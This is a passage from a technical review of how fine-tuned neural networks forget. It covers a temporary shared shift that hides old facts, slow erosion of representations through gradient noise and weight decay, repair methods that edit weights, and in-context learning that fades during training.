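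The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the people in A, so the recovery must have drawn on information that survived the collapse. Answer rankings also showed this directly in a version of the transformer without MLP layers. Its recall of A fell further, to 12 percent, but the right answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86 percent of A's facts. The model was choosing answers from the wrong half, but it had mostly not confused the old facts with one another.

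A single checkpoint could therefore be very misleading, and a researcher cannot tell from the number of training steps when to look. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the lowest point in the version without MLP layers came anywhere between step 34 and step 100, but always when the model recalled 36 to 44 percent of the new facts. This share depends on the size of the new dataset. With 125 new people instead of 500, it was 89 percent.

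### One shift for all the old facts

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory that maps keys to answers. A key stands for a question, such as where a given person comes from. Each key is a vector

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

where μ is a unit vector shared by all facts, e_i is a random unit vector specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about hometowns share structure in this way because they have much the same wording and differ mainly in the name.

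The model multiplies a key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length. This is a form of normalisation, which transformers also use. A second matrix, W₂, turns the result into a logit for each possible answer.

Fine-tuning on new facts moves the hidden states of old facts, even though their keys stay the same:

1. Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state. To reduce this loss, gradient descent changes W₁ in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ.
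2. Old fact a has the hidden state W₁k_a, so this change moves it in proportion to −(k_b · k_a) δ_b.
3. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap k_b · k_a is close to α. With α = 0.5 and the 128 dimensions of the simulations, it is 0.5, give or take about 0.08.

Averaging over all the new facts gives

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the mean of the δ_b. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. All the old hidden states therefore move in the same direction at the same speed, which is proportional to α.

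This common shift matters only if the errors on the new facts don't cancel out. Before fine-tuning, the model's guesses about unfamiliar people are spread over both halves of the answers. The right answers are all in B's half, so training on nearly every new fact moves probability towards that half.

Suppose the right answer to one of A's facts has a logit of 6, the next best answer in its half has 3, and the best answer in B's half has 2. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in B's half, that last answer rises to 7 and the model gets the fact wrong, though the right answer still leads its own half by 3. In the simulations, recall of A fell to 17 percent, but the right answer still ranked first in its half for 93 percent of A's facts. Recall of B is better because the shift raises the right answers to B's facts roughly as much as the wrong answers in the same half.

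### Why the shift recedes

Normalisation fixes the length of each hidden state, so as the shift grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks. If the shift has size s and the specific part has size σ, the specific part's share of the normalised length is σ/√(s² + σ²). This share is 100 percent without a shift, 71 percent when the two are equal, and 45 percent when the shift is twice as large.

At first, shrinking the specific parts helps with the new facts, because those parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the specific parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. Gradient descent then reduces the shift, which also uncovers the old facts. Palit and colleagues describe this with

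ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. The term γ_sh measures how far the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts.

The shared direction can move probability between the two halves, but it can't pick out an answer within a half, so γ_sh soon falls to nearly zero. The sign of γ_ind then determines whether the shift grows or recedes. It grows while γ_ind is negative and recedes once γ_ind turns positive.

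This takes a while because the model learns individual facts slowly. The error on one new fact affects that fact's hidden state with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. The common part of the errors affects every hidden state with a weight of α. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the common part has 64 times as much weight.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by removing one ingredient at a time:

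| Change to the simulation | Ingredient removed | Recall of A |
|---|---|---|
| Lower α, down to zero | Shared part of the keys | Collapse slows down, until only gradual forgetting is left |
| New answers from both halves | Concentration of the new answers | Gradual forgetting only |
| No normalisation, or a different nonlinearity (ReLU) in its place | Normalisation | Collapse without recovery |

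Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that could pull the shift back.

When the new answers come from both halves, the old hidden states still move together and nearly as far. But this movement pushes A's facts towards B's half only a tenth as strongly, so it does little harm. The distance a model's representations have moved is therefore a poor measure of what it has forgotten, because movement in some directions changes the answers much more than movement in others.

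Recovery is also incomplete, for three reasons. First, the force that reduces the shift fades as the model's errors on the new facts disappear. Second, W₂ keeps some of its bias towards B's half, and freezing W₂ during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56 to 61 percent. Third, each old fact drifts in its own way, and nothing reverses this drift. When the model gets one of A's facts wrong, it is twice as likely to give the answer for the new fact with the most similar key as the answer for a random new fact. The slower loss from this drift is the erosion phase, and Luo and colleagues likewise found that internal information deteriorates only after much longer fine-tuning.

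A training method that reduces or removes the collapse in recall may do little to protect what the model knows in the long run. Blocking the shared direction at every training step removed the collapse, but recall of A after 5,000 steps was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

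### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues used the transformers to test directly whether the common shift causes the collapse. At each checkpoint, they computed how the logits for each of A's facts had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged these changes over all of A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average from each fact's logits. In the transformer with MLP layers, this raised recall at the lowest point from 53 to 99 percent.

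The correction is the same for everyone in A, so it can't encode which person comes from which city. At most, it narrows the possible answers to one half, which still leaves more than 60. A guess among that many would rarely be right, so the facts must have come from the model.

Keeping only the common part of the change produced a shallower collapse than the full change did. This common shift brings many facts close to the point where the model gets them wrong, and their individual drift pushes them past it. With MLP layers, the drift contributes more, but it does not cause a collapse without the shift.

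To find which weights were responsible for the shift, the researchers also restored one group at a time to its values from before fine-tuning. In the version without MLP layers, the attention weights that determine what a head writes accounted for 84 percent of the shift and those that determine where it attends for 11 percent, so tracking only attention patterns could miss most of the change.

The facts in a pretrained language model are not so neatly separated. For OLMo 2 1B, the researchers tracked 422 facts, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship, and chose two sets of new facts whose answers began with different tokens. One set randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages to invented people. The other linked real products to their manufacturers. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, as when a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared direction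 should therefore remain useful for this set, and the shift should not recede.

Recall of the old facts first rose from 87 percent to about 93 percent, although the model had not learned anything new about them. In nearly all the cases it had got wrong, it had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but gave a higher probability to text that was not one of those answers. Fine-tuning on documents full of facts made it more likely to give an answer at all. Recall before fine-tuning had therefore understated how many of the old facts the model had already learned.

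With the invented people, recall then collapsed, partly recovered and gradually declined again, as in the small transformers. The collapse was deeper and lasted longer with a set four times as large. With the real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

Palit and colleagues edited the weights rather than subtracting an average from the logits, which would not work here because the prompts for the old facts vary too much. Singular value decomposition splits a change in a weight matrix into components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and has a size called its singular value. They removed the largest component from the change in each weight matrix in the model's layers or, as a control, a random component of the same size.

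| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Largest component removed | Random component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, from 90 to 40 percent for the invented people at step 400. To check whether it was simply undoing some of the fine-tuning, the researchers compared edited checkpoints from the run on real products with earlier, unedited ones that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old ones and the unedited model 73 percent, so the edit did more than undo some of the fine-tuning.

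This is good evidence that a shared shift can hide facts in a pretrained model. The explanation for when training reverses the shift has weaker support, because the invented people and the real products differ in more ways than how much their names reveal about them, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

### What a recovery can prove

Recovering an ability shows that the model still held the information only if the recovery method could not have supplied it. In Palit and colleagues' transformers, training on the new facts meets this condition because the new data contain nothing about A. Subtracting one shared vector from the logits also meets it.

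Recovering facts by editing the weights is less clear evidence that the fine-tuned model kept them, because removing part of the fine-tuning change partly restores the original model. Removing the whole change would restore every old fact, whether or not the fine-tuned model had kept it. Palit and colleagues removed only one component per matrix, which on average held about 15 percent of the change's squared size. One component can also hold little of the information needed to answer hundreds of different questions, because it can only add more or less of the same output vector. These limits, together with the random control, make it likely that most of the recovered facts were still in the fine-tuned weights.

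In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair models with almost the opposite edit. Their method keeps only the largest components of the change to each weight matrix. For a square matrix, it deletes every component whose singular value is less than about 2.86 times the median. They regard the small components as noise that accumulates during training and damages abilities unrelated to the new task. The method also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, but no data or further training.

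They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three points in 30 of the 126 cases. In the most extreme case, training on medical questions lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 93.0 to 1.1 percent. The repair recovered about 88 percent of that loss and, on average, 81 percent across the 30 cases. The models kept 97 percent of their performance on the new tasks.

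These results do not establish that the abilities were still in the fine-tuned weights, because the edit replaces many small components of the change with the original model's values. A cruder method, averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, restored 76 percent of the losses. The main advantage of Abro and Tahir's method was that it kept 73 percent of the improvements from fine-tuning on other benchmarks, compared with 56 percent for averaging. The repair can't distinguish suppression from erosion, but it is useful in either case to a developer who has the original weights.

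Timing may explain why deleting the largest component and deleting the smallest ones can both restore old abilities. In Palit and colleagues' transformer with MLP layers, removing the largest component changed the hidden states in almost exactly the direction of the common shift during the collapse, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. By step 1,200, the similarity had fallen to 0.49. Abro and Tahir studied fully fine-tuned models and much broader abilities than recalling a fact. Applying both edits to the same series of checkpoints would show whether they repair different kinds of damage.

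*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, which takes the model's hidden states as input and adds a correction just before the output. The side network has about 10 million parameters, roughly 0.13 percent of the main model's size. The researchers first trained such networks for several fine-tuned models, using labelled examples from the training sets of 15 general benchmarks. They then trained another network to generate a side network for a new model, based on how fine-tuning had changed that model's activations.

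The repaired models reached 93.4 percent of the original models' average score on those 15 benchmarks, but some scores rose above the original level. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4 percent before fine-tuning, 59.9 percent after fine-tuning on a reading task, and 70.4 percent after the repair. Restoring what fine-tuning had damaged can't raise a score above its original level. The side network had been trained on examples from these benchmarks, and some of the improvement probably came from that training.

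Other results look more like restored access to existing abilities. After fine-tuning on short commands to a voice assistant, the same model scored 0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, and the repair raised this to 35.8 percent, close to the original 39.3. Such a small network probably could not do that much mathematics without drawing on abilities in the main model. Attaching an equivalent side network to a model that never had the ability would help separate the side network's contribution from the main model's.

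Knowledge that does not return on its own may still be in the model. In OLMo, training on real products never brought the old facts back, and by step 400 the model recalled only 55 percent of them. Removing one component from each weight change raised recall to 79 percent, so some of the facts it had failed to recall were still stored.

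## How representations wear away after the behaviour has gone

Suppressed knowledge does not last indefinitely. Even where recall of facts about the invented people recovered, a slower loss continued. Luo and colleagues studied this kind of slow loss in a setting where they could watch a rule disappear first from a model's output and later from its representations. They give the clearest account so far of how the erosion happens and how long it takes.

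### A grammar with synonyms

The training data came from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each sequence starts from a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and so on. Luo and colleagues mainly used grammars with four levels of rules, which produce sequences of 16 tokens. Level 4 holds the rules for the root, and level 1 the rules that produce the tokens.

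In the main experiment, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol can turn into any of six pairs, which are therefore synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the root. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorise. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks trained to classify such sequences develop representations that hardly change when one synonym replaces another.

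Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences generated with the remaining rules. The new data contained no new rules, and the training neither penalised the deleted rules nor replayed old sequences. A sequence contains 15 symbols that need a rule, so only one in 32,768 of the original sequences was still possible.

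### Using a rule and interpreting it

The first of three measures is how often the model uses deleted rules. The researchers generated sequences with the model, used the original grammar to work out which rules had produced them, and calculated the share of symbols at each level that a deleted rule had expanded. This share starts at one half.

The second measure compares hidden states. Take a sequence x that uses only kept rules, and make a copy Rx in which a deleted synonym replaces the kept rule at one place. Both versions stand for the same symbols and call for the same continuation. The similarity between them is

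q = (1/d) · average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)

where ĥ is the hidden state at the second-to-last token, with each of its d = 512 coordinates rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If q is close to 1, the swap makes almost no difference to the model. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the symbol itself with a different one. A fall in q to that baseline means that the model separates a deleted synonym from the kept ones as sharply as it separates two different symbols.

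The third measure is the loss on the last token in three kinds of sequence. The first kind uses only kept rules, and the second uses only deleted rules. In the third kind, deleted rules appear only in the context and kept rules produce the last token, so a model can predict that token well only if it can still interpret the deleted rules.

Luo and colleagues also fitted linear probes to read a symbol from the hidden states. They fitted a new probe at every checkpoint, because an old one can fail when representations have moved but not eroded, as in the linear networks of *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026). They fitted the probes on data with only kept rules and tested them on data with only deleted synonyms at the probed symbol. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean only that the model encodes the deleted synonyms differently, so it doesn't prove erosion without the other measures.

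### Fast suppression and slow loss

Fine-tuning quickly cut the use of deleted rules from one half to nearly zero, starting at level 1 and ending at the root. The time this took at level ℓ was consistent with

t_ℓ ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2)

where m_keep is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With three kept rules, each level takes √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the one below:

| Level | 3^(ℓ/2) | Steps, if level 1 takes 100 |
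|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 173 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 300 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 520 |

The proposed reason is that the size of the training signal depends on how far the model's probabilities have to change. At level 1, a token could originally have about six partners, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, three of them have probability 1/3 and the others have probability zero. At higher levels, many chains of rules lead to the same token. Their effects partly average out, so the required change in a token's probability shrinks by a factor of about √3 per level.

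Pretraining was much more sensitive to level. From level 2 upwards, each further level took about six times as long to learn, in line with the six rules per symbol. Luo and colleagues think fine-tuning is faster because the model can reuse the representations it had to build during pretraining.

The representations lasted much longer than the behaviour. After the model had stopped using deleted rules at every level, q was still close to 1, and it began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. The representations at levels 1, 2 and 3 started to change at similar times, with no clear order this time. The loss on sequences with deleted rules only in the context stayed near its best possible value until q fell, and then the loss rose.

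Another test shows the same change in the model's output. The researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence from the original grammar and had it generate the second. After the fast suppression, it used almost only kept rules, even when the first half contained many deleted ones. Yet the two halves usually fitted together under a kept rule at the root, so the model had interpreted the first half correctly. Much later in fine-tuning, the halves often failed to fit, and nearly all of these failures occurred when the first half contained deleted rules.

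At that late stage, the share of deleted rules at the root rose again. The rise was a side effect of erosion, though it could look like the old behaviour coming back. When the model writes the second half without regard to the first, the result usually breaks the grammar and sometimes matches a deleted rule by chance.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Relearning results are broadly consistent with this. Luo and colleagues retrained checkpoints on the full original grammar and counted the steps until the share of deleted rules was back above 45 percent. When retrained from between the fast suppression and the slow loss, the model relearned levels 2 to 4 faster than a new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the root. From the last checkpoint, it relearned only the root faster than a new network and was slower at the three lower levels. This makes it less likely that the probes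 merely missed a new encoding, although the test covered only one random seed.

However, relearning began to slow while probe accuracy was still close to 1. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo. At level 1, relearning was slower than learning from scratch at every checkpoint, including those with intact representations. A shrinking or absent head start therefore doesn't establish that the representations have eroded.

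### Accumulated noise as the cause

Each training step uses a random batch of 128 sequences, so its gradient differs somewhat from the average over all sequences. Luo and colleagues propose that the average gradient neither damages nor protects the representations of deleted rules. The random differences between batches move the weights a little at each step, and over a very long time these movements destroy the representations.

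If so, the two timescales should depend differently on the learning rate η. The researchers trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. Under a steady push in one direction, a weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If the direction is random at each step, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is only η√t. After 10,000 steps, the distances are 10,000η and 100η. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

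- D/η under a steady push
- (D/η)² under noise.

Suppose suppression takes 1,000 steps at some learning rate and the loss of representations takes a million. At a third of that rate, suppression should take 3 times as many steps (3,000) and the loss of representations 9 times as many (9 million).

The experiments matched this prediction at three learning rates η, the highest ten times the lowest. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when the researchers multiplied the number of steps by η, while those for q and probe accuracy coincided only when they multiplied it by η². The distance of the weights from their pretrained values also followed the η² scaling in the later stage, and grew with the square root of time, as in a random walk.

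Fine-tuning also never fully stops lowering the probability of deleted rules, and this continued suppression might have damaged the representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest one (about 3,000 times less likely). With this bounded loss, the use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but q and probe accuracy declined just as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

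Together, the two tests are strong evidence that noise is the cause, although neither varied the noise itself. Adam would largely cancel the noise reduction from larger batches by rescaling the smaller updates, so a direct test would probably need a different optimiser.

### What a lower learning rate buys

A lower learning rate also slows learning of the new task, so it protects old representations only if it slows their decay even more. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned small English models on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps this took was inversely proportional to the rate. Combined with the result on noise, this means that training at a third of the learning rate takes three times as many steps, but the representations last for nine times as many.

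Marek and colleagues found less forgetting at lower learning rates, but each further reduction helped less. Forgetting caused by noise should keep shrinking as the rate falls, so the forgetting that remains probably has another cause, such as the average gradient or a lack of spare capacity. They also found that small models trained close to their capacity could not learn new information without overwriting old information.

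The benefit can be large in bigger models too. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared two settings for training Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a range of earlier abilities. This study and the one by Marek and colleagues measured only outputs, so they can't show whether the gentler training prevented erosion or just suppression.

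### Weight decay and anchoring

Like noise, weight decay can wear representations away, and many developers use it. It multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Weights that the training data do not maintain shrink to about 37 percent of their original size after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1.

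Luo and colleagues' main experiments had no weight decay. When they added it, the representations of deleted rules disappeared after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, if noise would not have destroyed them sooner. Weaker decay made them disappear only slightly earlier than they would have without it. Where weight decay is the main cause, cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore delay the disappearance threefold rather than ninefold.

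Two theoretical studies also identify weight decay as a risk. In the toy model of Masip and colleagues, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient, so it stays intact unless weight decay makes it fade. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, analysed image classifiers that learn new classes without seeing the old ones again. They proved that, late in training, the average signal left from an old class shrinks as (1 − ηλ)^t. They also found that weight decay helps keep old classes distinguishable by limiting the growth of the features for current classes.

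Both theories predict that the unused signal persists without weight decay, but Luo and colleagues saw it disappear. The theories' simplifications may explain the difference. Masip and colleagues' model adjusts each feature separately, but in a transformer the same weights process kept and deleted rules, so noisy updates from one can disturb the other. Lanzillotta and colleagues assume that updates late in training affect only the directions that separate the current classes.

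Luo and colleagues also pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values θ₀ by adding ηλ(θ₀ − θ) to the weights θ at each step. A weak pull delayed the loss of representations. With a strong enough pull, the weights stopped moving away from θ₀ and probe accuracy stayed close to 1 for the whole run. The fast suppression was almost the same with either method at every strength, because it needs only a small change in the weights.

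Anchoring could thus help a developer who wants to change a model's habits without destroying the representations behind them. It would be the wrong choice for removing a dangerous ability, because the ability would be suppressed but not erased. A small amount of old data can have a similar effect. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' classifiers, a few old examples were enough to keep the old classes separable inside the network, but the output layer needed far more to keep classifying them correctly.

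### Random walks among equally good weights

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) gives a mathematical basis for the idea that noise can move representations without affecting performance. It analyses a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix U to get a hidden state, then multiplies that by a matrix W to get its output, WUx. For any rotation Q, replacing U with Q⁻¹U and W with WQ changes the hidden state but not the output, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The network therefore has a continuous set of equally good weights.

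Noise that pushes the weights off the set of equally good solutions raises the error, and training pushes them back. Nothing opposes noise that moves the weights along the set, so they take a random walk within it and the hidden representations slowly rotate.

In that network no ability is lost, because the data still cover the whole task. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reserves the term "representational drift" for such cases and counts a change that affects performance as learning or forgetting. Luo and colleagues use the term more broadly and apply it to drift that ends in forgetting. Their drift probably ends that way because fine-tuning drops some rules from the data. Many sets of weights can then fit the new data equally well, including ones that misinterpret the deleted rules, and a random walk among them can lead away from the weights that interpret those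 rules correctly. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's finding that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly also fits this explanation, since the deleted rules never occur in the new data.

The theory is less clear about how drift depends on the learning rate, η. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) derives two phases for stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training on random samples. The weights first approach the set of good solutions in about 1/η steps, then drift along it over about 1/η² steps. This matches the two timescales in Luo and colleagues' experiments. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, however, the rate of drift grows as η³, so cutting the learning rate to a third would make a given amount of drift take 27 times as long.

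Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, explains when each rule applies. If noise pushes the weights along the set even when they lie exactly on it, drift grows as η². If noise can push them along the set only after moving them off it, drift grows as η³. Inputs that the network has learned to ignore can supply this noise. These results are for plain gradient descent, so the size of Adam's updates remains the more direct reason to expect a factor of nine in the grammar experiments.

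### From the grammar to real languages

Luo and colleagues looked for the same two stages in a transformer with 34 million parameters. They pretrained it on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps. The model stopped writing French well before step 100.

The researchers tracked the model's internal representation of French by comparing its hidden states for normal sentences with those for the same sentences after shuffling all but the first and last words. If the two become similar, the model no longer represents what makes the sentence coherent. The similarity rose rapidly only after about step 100. Until then, a relevant French context helped the model predict an English sentence as much as an English context did. By the end, French context helped it little more than it helped a model that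 had never learned French.

The researchers then retrained the model on bilingual text, starting from different checkpoints. From step 100, it recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, recovery took much longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English took to learn French. That English-only model still learned French faster than an untrained model, so a head start over an untrained model can come from related knowledge rather than surviving traces of the lost ability.

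English and Turkish gave similar results, although their syntax differs much more. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the two languages being closely similar. It also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned on French or Turkish instead of English.

These experiments establish the order of events more firmly than the cause. Weight decay is unlikely to be the cause, because its timescale at the settings used, 1/(ηλ), is about 167,000 steps, longer than the whole run, and the English-French models showed the same pattern without it. But the learning-rate test covered only the artificial grammar. French faded within hundreds of steps, fast enough that the average gradient from English text may have contributed.

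The evidence from larger models is more limited. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing code. They rewrote Python files to use only one style of indentation, or only one way of inserting values into text, and tracked the styles they had removed. The two timescales separated only in some cases. The 30,000 training steps may have been too few for erosion to show, or the removed styles may share too much with the kept ones to fade separately.

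### Higher levels, new rules and reinforcement learning

The formula for suppression time fits the data better than its assumptions justify. It assumes that the model adjusts only how it reads out fixed features, and that the first training signal stays the same until the behaviour changes. Both assumptions hold only at level 1. Luo and colleagues trained a linearised version of the model, which can't change its features. It matched the real model's timing at level 1 but was slower at higher levels, so some change in the features must matter even in the fast stage, while q is still close to 1.

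The formula also simplifies the calculated signal by assuming that fine-tuning keeps only a small fraction of the rules. If it keeps half of them, the full expression predicts that suppression takes 3.8 times as long at level 4 as at level 1, rather than 5.2 times. The simpler formula still lined up the measured curves well.

Training on new rules has a different effect from deleting old ones. Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with randomly drawn ones and left the other levels unchanged. The model's loss soon approached that of a model that could use only the levels below the change. With new rules at level 1, the model did little better than random guessing, even though the rules at levels 2 to 4 were the same as before. It then relearned the grammar one level at a time, much more slowly. The measurements tracked how well the model represented the new grammar, so they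 don't show whether it still held the old rules.

It is also unknown whether reinforcement learning produces the same two timescales. Some researchers have argued that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it trains a model on its own outputs. Joshi and colleagues dispute that explanation. In one of their comparisons, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched a reinforcement learning method on the new task, with essentially no loss of earlier abilities. To compare erosion under the two kinds of training, researchers would therefore have to tune the learning rate for each and train long enough for noise to build up.

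## Structures that training builds and later replaces

A network can also lose a mechanism while its training data stay the same. It may rely on one mechanism for a long stretch of training, then switch to another that fits the data slightly better. The best-studied example is in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this ability often fades even as the training loss keeps falling. Researchers had generally assumed that a model would keep it once it had formed.

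### In-context learning that fades

The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 images of each character. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could look for a match and copy its label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. Either strategy was enough to solve every training sequence.

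To tell the strategies apart, the researchers tested the model on sequences in which the characters had new labels, 0 or 1, assigned at random, so that memorised labels were no help. They also tested it on sequences without a matching character, where the model could only use memorised labels. In a 12-layer model, accuracy with the random labels rose to a peak and then faded away, while accuracy on memorised labels slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs continued for 50 million.

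Both the data and the model's size affected how quickly the ability to learn from context faded. The decline was slower when the data had more characters, or when its distribution was moderately skewed, with a few common characters and many rare ones. More images per character raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Depth had no consistent effect, but wider models kept the ability longer. When the data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped only memorisation, so wider models probably don't learn better from context. They may have more room for both strategies.

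The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. A moderate penalty stopped the decline for the full length of the runs, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels. However, these models memorised few labels or none. Weight decay instead weakened the deleted grammar rules studied by Luo and colleagues, because nothing in the new data counteracted the shrinking of their weights. In the in-context learning runs, both strategies still worked on the training data, and the penalty favoured the one that needed smaller weights.

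### Four tests for two strategies

In a 2025 study, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fading in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a query image. Adding rotated and flipped copies increased the number of characters to 12,800.

The researchers tested each checkpoint with four kinds of sequence, which they call evaluators. Suppose that character X always has the label 24 during training and character Y always has 25. The query in each of these examples is an image of X:

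| Evaluator | What comes before the query | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | X and Y, labelled 0 and 1 | Copying the label of the matching image |
| In-weights learning | Two other characters with their usual labels | Recalling 24 without any help from the context |
| Context-constrained | Two other characters, one of them labelled 24 | Recognising 24 as X's label when it appears in the context |
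| Flip | X labelled 25 and Y labelled 24 | Either answer is possible: copying gives 25, recall gives 24 |

The model almost never recalled a label that was missing from the context. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, it did so in only 0.08 percent of cases, compared with about 0.008 percent expected by chance. Yet it became very good at the context-constrained test. It had learned which label belongs to which character, but could use that knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. A researcher who tested only for copying and pure recall would have seen copying disappear but missed the ability that replaced it.

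Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model could pass tests of both strategies, so those tests could not show which strategy determined its answers on ordinary sequences. The flip evaluator could show this because the two strategies give different answers on its sequences. On a scale where always copying scores 1 and always using recall scores 0, the model started close to 1 after in-context learning had formed, passed through 0.5 and ended at 0.

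### Swapping layers between checkpoints

At its peak, in-context learning relied on an induction circuit. First-layer heads attended from each label to the image before it, and second-layer heads copied the label whose image matched the query.

By the end of training, the second-layer heads were still copying labels. When Singh and colleagues forced one of these heads to attend to a particular label, the model gave that label as its answer. But the first-layer heads now attended from each label to the label itself. They think the first layer had learned to turn each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer could match against the query as before. They could not verify this directly.

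To find out which change mattered, they combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. This grafting test had two versions:

1. They took the second layer and the output weights from the end of training, when in-context learning had gone, and inserted them into every earlier checkpoint. After the initial plateau, these hybrids behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoints, including during the rise and fall of in-context learning.
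2. They took the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint and combined them with the second layers of later checkpoints. The behaviour stayed nearly the same from that checkpoint onwards.

The final second layer supported in-context learning when paired with a first layer from the right period of training. It could not have done so if training had deleted the second-layer part of the induction circuit. Training had therefore repurposed the second-layer heads, which served the new strategy while keeping what they needed for the old one. The first-layer heads had stopped doing their part of the old computation, and the test can't show whether they retained any trace of it.

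On flip sequences, the second-layer heads switched their attention from the label that in-context learning would copy to the other label, mainly because the first layer had changed. Grafting can locate the source of such a switch, but a failed graft is as hard to interpret as a failed patch between models.

The researchers also, in effect, ran a relearning test on half of the network. They trained models on data where labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only in-context learning could work. Models trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, but models learned quickly when their second layer and output weights were copied from the end of the original run and frozen.

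Part of that head start could have been left over from the earlier period of in-context learning. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a run whose data allowed only the context-constrained strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not. A component that suits another strategy can therefore become too specialised to be reused.

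### Why the temporary strategy forms at all

The shared second layer also helps explain why the model learns a strategy that it later abandons. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a toy model of four vectors, trained to minimise

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the vectors' entries in every possible combination, and the stars mark the values to be learned. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and the context-constrained strategy needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent the two roles the first layer can play.

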